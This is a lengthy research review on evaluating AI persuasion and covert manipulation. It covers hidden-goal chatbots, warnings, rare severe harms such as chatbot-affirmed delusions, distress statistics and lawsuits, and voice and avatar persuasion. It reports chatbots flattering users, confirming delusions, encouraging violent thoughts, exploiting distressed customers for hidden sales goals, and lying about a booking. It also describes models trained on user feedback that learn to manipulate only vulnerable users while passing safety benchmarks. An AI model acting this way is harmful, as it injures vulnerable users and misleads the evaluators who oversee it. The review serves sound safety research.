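| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
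| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: found the chatbot helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures of 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal. The gap is large either way, at 33 or 26.5 percentage points.

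This study is better evidence of unnoticed influence than the writing study. In purchase decisions, the hidden goal raised harmful switches by at least 26 percentage points, but only 13% of people mentioned a hidden motive. Even if all of them had switched to a harmful option every time, they couldn't account for the whole increase. However, nobody asked participants directly whether they suspected a motive, so some may have had doubts that they didn't mention when they described their experience.

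Giving the chatbot a list of strategies did not clearly increase harmful choices, and instructions to manipulate also added little in most of the DeepMind trial. The list may have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, roughly 11 people mentioned a hidden motive with the list and 5 without it, but each group had only about 40 people.

The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to real shopping. The products had no names or brands, participants couldn't look them up, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. They were also choosing for an imaginary user whose needs the researchers had written in advance. People spending their own money might check a suspicious offer before buying. But someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may have no independent source to check the advice against.

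A model can also favour one side without being asked to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three models. The models had no instructions to persuade, but they tended to favour the Democratic candidate, and his lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after the conversations. Evaluators would miss this kind of influence if they only tested models that had been given a goal, or only looked for bad intentions on the developer's part.

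### Warnings and labels

If people resist persuasion once they recognise it, a warning should help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a warning on 3,208 Americans and have not yet been peer reviewed. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a model instructed to change their views on housing policy or another political question.

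The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Some participants also learned which side the model would argue for. This more specific warning worked about as well as the general one, although the experiment might have missed a modest difference. Overall trust in AI did not clearly fall.

In the second experiment that Dolan describes, researchers told some participants before they wrote that their writing assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach measurably reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

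The results may differ because someone who argues with a chatbot can look for holes in its case, which may not help if opinions change through the act of writing. The writing experiment also had less chance of detecting a benefit. It divided 1,097 people among at least four groups, an average of fewer than 275 in each, so it may have missed a partial reduction.

It's also possible that Orchinik and Rand's warning changed what people reported more than what they believed. A person who has just read that chatbots manipulate people may not want to admit that one has changed their mind. Wood and Quinn's review gives some reason to worry about this, as it describes people who adjust their stated opinions to avoid looking gullible. Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment included a choice between two charities, but they combined it with four survey questions, so the overall result doesn't show whether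 the warning also changed behaviour.

Labels that only disclose AI authorship seem less useful. In a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about public policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an AI, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and some saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no clear difference to how persuasive the message was. In the British transparency experiment, however, a chatbot was less persuasive when people learned that it had been instructed to persuade. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, because a label about authorship doesn't reveal an aim to persuade.

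Orchinik and Rand's result also gives a rough idea of how far experiments might understate covert influence. In the 2024 and 2025 election experiments, people knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and without that knowledge they might have moved up to twice as far. Doubling every published effect would be a mistake, because most earlier participants were in a similar position to Orchinik and Rand's comparison group, who also knew that they were in a study and talking to an AI.

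### How to measure what people miss

Researchers can't rely on participants to report influence they didn't notice, but they can compare what people report with what they do.

Researchers can use a cover story to keep participants off their guard. Sabour and colleagues described their experiment as a study of personalised decision-making. Most of Jakesch and colleagues' participants thought the researchers wanted to know their opinions of social media or how they used writing assistants, and only about 14% suspected that the study was about the assistant's effect on their views. A cover story also reduces demand effects. To reduce these effects, Williams-Ceci and colleagues hid the key question among others on unrelated topics.

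Researchers then need to find out what participants noticed without giving it away. They can do this with questions that become gradually more specific:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the assistant seem unusual?
3. Did the assistant favour one side?
4. Which side did it favour, and how sure are you?
5. Did it affect your own answers?

The order matters because the third question alone could create a suspicion that the participant never had. Participants shouldn't be able to change earlier answers. Researchers also need to ask these questions of people who had a neutral assistant. If 30% of people with a biased assistant call it biased, but so do 20% of people with a neutral one, many of the 30% are probably guessing, and real detection is closer to 10 percentage points. Jakesch and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their comparison group had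 no assistant.

Measuring behaviour is useful because it doesn't depend on people's insight into themselves. An evaluator could give participants real money to spend in an online shop, randomly assign them to a neutral assistant or one that secretly favours a brand, and compare what they buy. Jakesch and colleagues recorded every keystroke, which let them see how much of each post came from the assistant. Behavioural records can't show what a person noticed, so they work best alongside the step-by-step questions.

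The timing of the questions also matters, because people remember their old opinions badly. Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because stating an opinion first might have made them feel committed to it. Random assignment should have made these earlier beliefs about equal across the groups, but the answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant participants had used. People who unknowingly revise their memory of an old view will report less change than there was. Measuring opinions weeks beforehand, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, avoids both problems. A later, seemingly unrelated survey could show whether the change lasts.

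After the main measurement, researchers could also tell a randomly chosen half of the participants exactly what the assistant had done, then ask everyone for their opinion again. If people who learn about the influence return to their old views, they probably wouldn't have accepted it had they known. If they don't, they may have come to agree with the arguments, or they may be unable to undo the effect. Asking them for their reasons could help tell these two explanations apart.

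This last possibility is an ethical problem for covert experiments, which usually rely on a debriefing to undo their effects. Telling people about the biased writing assistant did not reverse its effect, but in the conspiracy experiments a second chatbot that corrected specific false claims lowered belief again. Covert studies should therefore use low-stakes topics and correct the specific arguments that participants saw. Sabour and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, which protected people who might have been easier to influence but left them out of the results.

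## Vulnerable people and rare large effects

Excluding people with health conditions, as Sabour and colleagues did, protects them, but it leaves researchers with little evidence about the people a chatbot might harm most. Since 2024, news reports and lawsuits have described users who became deluded or suicidal during long conversations with chatbots. If chatbots cause such crises, they probably affect only a tiny share of users this way. That could still be a great many people, and an ordinary persuasion trial could easily miss them.

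### How an average can hide severe harm

Suppose a chatbot moves 1 user in 500 by 50 points on an attitude scale and has no effect on the other 499. The average rises by only 0.1 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need nearly a million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. The unusually large 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 participants in total.

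The average can improve even when someone is harmed. If a chatbot raises the mood of 99 people by 5 points each and lowers one person's by 50, the average goes up by about 4.5 points.

One remedy is to count the people whose answers change a lot, as Costello and colleagues did when they reported how many participants moved by at least 40 points. Researchers need the same count for a comparison group, because a few people there will also give very different answers the second time, for example because they clicked in the wrong place.

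Counting severe cases doesn't help much if they are so rare that a trial contains none. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and nobody has a severe reaction. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, so a rate as high as 0.3% is still just about compatible with the result. Statisticians use the rule of three for such results, which is that after no cases among n people, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 divided by n.

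For a service with a billion users, 0.3% is 3 million people. The true number might be zero, but the trial can't rule out 3 million. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the chatbot would harm 100,000 users, and a trial of 1,000 people would see no cases about 90% of the time. These estimates also assume that participants resemble ordinary users and use the chatbot in the same way. A volunteer's ten-minute chat about rail policy is a poor guide to how a chatbot affects somebody who talks to it every night for weeks.

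Crises also happen without chatbots, so researchers would have to show that crises were more common among chatbot users. If 1 person in 1,000 would have a crisis during the study anyway and the chatbot doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Signs of distress among chatbot users

Companies can look for rare cases among far more people than any trial could recruit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column of the table applies those estimates to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

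| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change the estimates a lot, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. Among a million users, it would flag 90 people in crisis and about 1,000 who were not. Counting the flags would therefore overestimate the number of people in crisis about elevenfold. But the detector would also miss anyone who kept their distress to themselves.

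OpenAI says that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on these subjects by 65 to 80%. This measures the model's behaviour and doesn't show whether users were better off. Judging the replies is also hard. The clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use popular products too, and some turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but notes that there are hardly any figures for patients. To work out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk, researchers would need to know how common the same signs are among similar people who don't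 use it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions.

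In 0.076% of conversations, Claude's responses had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Claude mostly did this by agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and less often by inventing facts. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

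In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to go against their own values. For example, some sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably too low, because many people never return to a chat to say what happened next. Classifier errors could also make them too high. The main validation result was that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human rating, so a moderate case rated severe would have counted as a success. When cases are this rare, a few such mistakes could change the rate considerably.

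Anthropic's 0.076% can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, because OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms in a given week, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot's replies could mislead somebody.

### Delusions in case reports and court cases

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look so far at conversations of this kind. The researchers examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and flattered or excessively agreed with the user in more than 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases.

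In these logs, chatbots affirmed delusions, sometimes over thousands of messages. The logs aren't reliable evidence of how often this happens, because the participants volunteered and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. There was also no comparison group, and chatbots may flatter users just as much in long conversations that end harmlessly.

Psychiatrists have begun to publish individual cases, and these show how hard it is to identify a cause:

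- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode itself to a substance.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations. Over three months of messages, a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to investigate physical causes.
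- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began to spend most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis. The chatbot can't have caused the original illness if he took it up only then, though it may have made recovery harder.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, notes that "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. It concludes that reports of it can suggest how a chatbot might make delusions worse but can't establish that it does. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that this could happen when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively and the chatbot keeps agreeing with them.

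In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of delusions, dependency and suicide. One of them, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced three more in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and filing a suit doesn't establish that they are true.

According to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*, Michael Lines alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, although he had told it repeatedly that he took medication for bipolar disorder. He later attempted suicide. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support. The company has acknowledged that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, the model Lines used, too flattering and agreeable.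 It withdrew the update and, in February 2026, retired the model.

In another suit, John Jacquez alleges that GPT-4o drove him into a psychosis that lasted for months. Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years* reports that he has schizoaffective disorder and had been in hospital three times before he used ChatGPT. He says he was stable from 2019 to 2024. Given his history, he might have relapsed anyway, but the stable years make it more plausible that something new contributed.

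A history of illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause of a crisis, because something harmless to most people can still trigger one in those who are prone to it. But a single case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and neither can a collection of cases that came to light because a chatbot was involved. Surveys also leave the cause unclear. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that people with signs of dependency on chatbots have more mental health symptoms. Chatbot use may cause the symptoms, the symptoms may lead people to use chatbots, or something else, such as isolation or lack of sleep, may cause both.

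### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A developer could create a chatbot that harms only vulnerable people without meaning to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this might happen in a simulation. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In one setting, it played a therapist:

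1. A simulated user described a temptation, such as a wish to take drugs again.
2. The chatbot replied, and another model decided whether that user would give the reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the process for several rounds.

Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do what they wanted. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that clue.

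The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language as it had before training, so these tests missed the change. A test with 100 typical users would include only about two of the people the model treated differently, and a general set of questions might not represent any of them.

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both worked poorly. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data. In another setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about having made a booking, it stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

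The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely that is in a real product. All the users were simulated, partly for ethical reasons, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward harmful advice. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Later evidence suggests that real users sometimes reward replies that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But on 360 test prompts, the model Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training did not push Claude strongly toward or away from replies with this potential. The risk may depend on how directly a developer trains on users' ratings.

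*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how models behave when companies instruct them to sell something, testing 15 models in 540 invented situations. In one, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model always recommended the refund. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

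Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's choice. The other, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money problems to promote the choice. To check that the models were responding to vulnerability, the researchers compared each message with one that said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Among the nine open-source models, the hidden goal increased exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. The difference was 6.7 points for anxious customers, and there was no difference for customers who had nobody to talk to.

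This test doesn't replicate the 2024 experiment, because the models were following instructions and had not learned from feedback. The customers were also scripted, so the results show which ones the models tried to exploit but not whether a real person would have given in.

### What research ethics rules out

Researchers could settle many of these questions by randomly assigning vulnerable people to a manipulative chatbot, but no ethics committee should allow it. American rules for research on people draw on the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Committees in other countries apply similar principles.

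The principle of respect for persons requires that participants understand what they are agreeing to, agree freely and be able to leave at any time. Someone having a psychotic episode may be unable to consent, so the people of most concern are often missing from the start. Others may leave because a conversation upsets them, and researchers then lose the final measurement for the people it affected. An experiment without consent, like the one a team ran on Reddit users, would avoid these problems but violate this principle.

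Under the principle of beneficence, researchers have to keep risks low and justify them by the likely benefits, so they screen out people in crisis. Some studies go further, as the DeepMind trial did by leaving vulnerable groups to future work. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to a chatbot's influence and 1 in 10 of those would have a severe reaction. An unscreened trial of 1,000 people would produce two severe cases on average. If screening removed 90% of the susceptible people, the average would fall to 0.2, and most trials would have none.

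Researchers also have to avoid lasting harm, so they choose topics that matter little to participants and stop if somebody becomes distressed. This means they can't observe the full course of a delusion that takes months to develop. Debriefing tells participants which claims were false, so researchers also can't observe what they would have believed or done months later if they hadn't found out. Researchers could delay the debriefing, but this would leave people misled for longer.

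The principle of justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who gets the benefits. It would be wrong to recruit psychiatric patients on the grounds that they are easy to manipulate. But leaving them out of all research would give developers evidence about how to protect most users and only guesses about how to protect patients. That is a good reason to study patients' existing chatbot use, or to test safeguards with them under clinical supervision, but it doesn't justify exposing them to manipulation.

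### Partial substitutes

Evaluators can measure small, reversible losses instead of serious ones, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they let people risk part of a bonus. But serious harm may come about differently. Someone who invests £1 after a short chat probably isn't going through a milder version of what happens to someone who develops a delusion over three months.

Researchers could use screening data to look for vulnerable groups within a safe experiment. They could measure loneliness, mood or a tendency towards unusual beliefs in advance, then check whether the treatment effect grows with any of them. They would have to extrapolate the trend to people more severely affected than anyone in the study, and it might not continue.

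It is also unclear which traits to measure. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no such pattern for trust, familiarity with AI or how widely people followed the news. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait and depends partly on how a message is framed. If so, a questionnaire might miss someone who becomes vulnerable later, for example after a breakup.

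Simulated patients let evaluators test a chatbot on crises without endangering anyone. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used 30 invented people based on 40 published sources about real cases. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who said they had experienced delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of those conversations. These tests can show that a chatbot affirms delusions, which is reason enough to fix it, but they can't show how its replies would affect a person. The simulations also may not be very lifelike. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients with alcohol problems received only middling ratings for whether they could pass as real.

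Monitoring after release covers the people whom trials exclude, including those in crisis. Its main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Companies could sometimes create one, because they often release updates to some users before others. If a company chose the first group at random and signs of delusion rose only in that group, the update would be a likely cause. But outsiders would depend on the company to run the comparison and publish the result, and the harm would already have happened. Automated detection is also imperfect. The best detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained recognised exploitative sales pressure with 79% accuracy, and did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

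Finally, researchers can study persuasion that is meant to help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a waiting list. Such trials can ethically include patients and show how far a chatbot can influence them. However, a model's skill at helpful persuasion may be a poor guide to its skill at harmful persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, Gemini 3 Pro was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at talking people out of a theory but worse at talking them into one, so testing only protective persuasion would have misidentified the more dangerous model.

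## Voice, images, video and robots

Nearly all the major persuasion trials used typed chat. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that most evaluations, including their own, did so. The DeepMind trial and the conspiracy experiments also used typed chat, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments as text-based. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also used typed conversations.

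Anyone who applies these text-only results more widely assumes that a model persuades about as well when it speaks, shows pictures or has a body. This assumption matters more as voice products improve. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice feature around models that listen and speak at the same time, so users can interrupt them as they would a person.

### Why speech could persuade less, or more

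Chatbots seem to change opinions on policy mainly by making many claims. When researchers limited the AI's speed and message length, coached debaters were about as persuasive as the AI. Speech imposes a similar limit, because most people can read faster than people normally talk.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how many claims an AI might make in a spoken conversation. In the 2026 experiments with elite debaters, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and made about 37 claims. The restricted version wrote about 350 words and made 12 claims, or one every 29 words. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports spoken conversations with GPT-4o in which the two sides together used about 1,310 words in ten minutes. If the AI spoke half of those words and made claims as often per word as the restricted version did, it would make about 22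 claims.

The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, or about 2.6 points for each halving of the number of claims. A drop from 37 claims to 22 would therefore reduce an effect of around 14 points by about 2. This assumes that a spoken claim is as persuasive as a written one, although listeners can't skim or reread.

The loss of persuasiveness from shorter replies could also be smaller. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, researchers told one version of the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This roughly halved their length but did not clearly weaken the effect. However, two similar comparisons in the study had margins of error of about 4 points, so an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a loss of 2 points.

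Speech may also contain more padding. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI and found that the spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones. People may also be less open with a machine that talks. The Marketing Science Institute's summary *How to Communicate With AI Agents* reports that people prefer to share information with a human agent by voice but with an AI by text, because text seems the more authentic way for a machine to communicate.

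A voice can express warmth, confidence or urgency, and a face adds eye contact and expression. People may find it harder to refuse a request from something that seems to be looking at them. Speech also moves at the speaker's pace, so listeners have less time to check a claim or think of a reply. A cloned voice can exploit people's trust in a friend or relative.

These effects work in opposite directions, so we can't tell by reasoning alone whether a text-only test understates or overstates how persuasive a model is when it speaks. The answer may also depend on the task. Speech could be less persuasive than text for a detailed argument about rail policy but more persuasive for an urgent plea for money.

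### Talking avatars and typed chatbots

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, made one of the most direct comparisons so far. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. One group had no conversation, one typed to a chatbot, and the other four each talked aloud to a different animated character: an unnamed woman, a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, or a likeness of the actress Emma Watson. The conversations were about sustainable shopping and lasted at least five minutes.

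Before and after, participants chose between two products at the same price, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as shampoo and fruit. They also answered questions about their environmental attitudes on a scale of 1 to 7. The table shows how each group differed from the group that had no conversation, adjusted for participants' initial responses.

| Agent | Low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Environmental attitudes (1 to 7) |
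|---|---|---|
| Typed chatbot | 0.00 | -0.05 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48 | +0.14 |
| Beluga whale | +0.49 | +0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61 | +0.22 |

All four avatars clearly changed product choices, but only the whale clearly changed attitudes. No agent clearly changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause or how willing they were to share climate information.

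Comparing the unnamed woman with the typed chatbot is the best test of the medium, because neither had a special identity and both had the same facts. The avatar led by 0.40 choices (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), but its 0.11-point lead on attitudes could have been due to chance.

This study is evidence that a talking character can be more persuasive than typed chat, but its typed chatbot was unusually weak. The typed chatbot had no measurable effect on choices, whereas those in the political trials clearly changed opinions. The instructions may explain the difference, because they let each agent mention the main packaging comparison only once and give other figures only if the participant asked. This largely removed the typed chatbot's usual advantage of supplying many facts quickly.

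The comparison also can't separate the effects of the voice, the face and the act of speaking, because the avatar had all three and the chatbot had none. The agents also used somewhat different language. An automated classifier found prompts to reflect in 84% of the typed chatbot's passages and 72% of the unnamed woman's. Participants did not buy or receive any products, so they might choose differently in a shop.

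About two months later, after some participants had talked to their agent a second time, the unnamed woman led the group without a conversation by 0.26 choices, which could have been chance. The whale's lead was still clear at 0.66 choices, so which character people talk to may matter more in the long run than whether it talks. But the whale did not clearly outperform the other avatars on average.

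An earlier trial, *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), had 92 people talk to an AI for about seven minutes. In three of the four groups, the AI played the participant's future self, through text, voice or a realistic aged avatar. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions of the future self made people feel more connected to their future than the neutral chatbot did, with no clear difference among the three.

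Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the quality of the conversation matters more than its medium, but their trial was too small to support this. With about 23 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two media only if that difference was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is far larger than most effects in persuasion research. The outcome it measured was a feeling participants had about themselves. Even if the medium doesn't affect that feeling, it might still matter in an argument about immigration.

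The trial did suggest that the medium affects what people talk about. Text conversations focused more on careers, while voice and avatar conversations turned more often to personal reflection. If people tell a voice assistant more about their inner life, it may have more opportunity to exploit what they say, and a test that holds the content constant across media would not detect this.

### A trial that used only speech

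Frantzi and colleagues tested spoken persuasion on a larger scale, though without a typed group for comparison. They asked 616 British participants to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Participants then either talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes or recorded a short audio clip of their own views. The researchers told some versions of the model to defend one side, but told none of them to persuade.

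People who talked to the model that defended "not far enough" moved 0.96 points towards its view, compared with those who made a recording. When the model defended "too far", people moved 0.38 points the other way. When it had no assigned position, they still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The largest shift is equivalent to 9.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, almost the same as the 9.4-point average in the 2025 typed experiments. The match is probably a coincidence, because the trials differed in their topics, instructions and comparison groups. Still, the result strongly suggests that AI can change opinions through media other than typed chat. The trial used GPT-4o, an older model, so it provides little evidence about current voice models.

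It also gives evaluators a reason to distrust participants' own ratings. People rated the model about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although its actual effects differed. Flattery and reluctance to challenge the user were associated with higher persuasiveness ratings but not with larger changes of opinion. A pleasant voice could similarly make a conversation feel more convincing without changing anyone's mind.

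### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI ran an earlier test of GPT-4o's voice in 2024. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states where the Senate race was not close, presumably to avoid influencing a real contest. Some people heard a recorded clip of either the AI or a human, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured the effect on which party people said they would support.

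The AI clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted it 65% as much as the human ones. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, it measured an effect of 0.8% for AI conversations and -0.72% for AI clips, which suggests that little or nothing had lasted.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and just inside medium for text. The text test compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with professionally written articles on particular political topics. The AI did no better overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. The voice test measured effects on party preferences, which are probably harder to shift, and compared the AI with human speakers. The difference in ratings could come from the topics or the human comparisons as easily as from the use of voice or text, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in text.

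The test is now mainly of historical interest. By 2026, AI models were more persuasive in text than champion debaters, and voice systems had improved too. A current voice model might beat a professional canvasser by phone, but the 2024 result can't show whether it would. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a risk, so its framework doesn't require it to repeat the test.

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4o's safeguards carried over to speech. It converted its text safety tests into audio, then judged transcripts of the model's replies. The model avoided unsafe content 93% of the time in audio and 95% in text. There was anecdotal evidence that background noise and interruptions weakened the safeguards. Some testers also worried that false claims might be more persuasive if the model spoke them with emotion.

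Transcripts are a poor way to check speech for manipulation, because they leave out tone. "You should decide today" can be a neutral reminder or pressure, depending on how someone says it. The AI judge in the DeepMind trial looked for false urgency and appeals to guilt in written replies. If evaluators used the same method on transcripts of speech, they would probably count too few manipulative tactics.

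### Four weeks of text or voice

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI have compared text and voice over a longer period, but they studied people's wellbeing rather than their beliefs. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses data from the same trial, describes the design. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

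The main outcomes included loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness, but Albrecht and colleagues note that its advantages shrank with prolonged use. A researcher who measured people only after the first few days might therefore have overestimated the benefit of voice.

These outcomes relate only indirectly to persuasion. Someone who depends on a chatbot may be more willing to take its advice, but the trial did not test this. A future trial could have the chatbot recommend a particular charity or product on the last day and compare how many people in each group follow the recommendation.

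### Pictures, video and familiar voices

Unlike typed arguments, a generated image or video can make people think they have seen something that never happened. For example, a fake video can appear to show a candidate taking a bribe.

*The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2021) is the closest well-known comparison, but it predates realistic AI video. It compared political videos with written versions of the same content. Video was only slightly more persuasive than text. Its advantage was larger in making people believe that the event they saw or read about had really happened.

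Researchers testing generated video should therefore measure both whether participants think the event took place and whether the video changed their view of the policy or candidate. If they measured only the change in view, they could conclude that video was harmless when it had planted a false belief.

Paid experiments may also hide one of video's main advantages, because participants have to read the written version. In ordinary life, many people would scroll past a page of text but stop for a video. If a video were only 10% more persuasive among people who pay attention, but three times as many people watched it as would read the text, its total effect would be 3.3 times as large. This is one reason to be careful about using laboratory results to dismiss AI-made political advertisements.

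Voice cloning, in which AI imitates a particular person's voice, persuades people differently from better arguments or a more pleasant tone. A father who thinks his daughter is calling from a police station may send money without hearing any good argument. The debater experiments can't show how much more persuasive voice cloning would make an AI, because the persuaders were all strangers to the participants.

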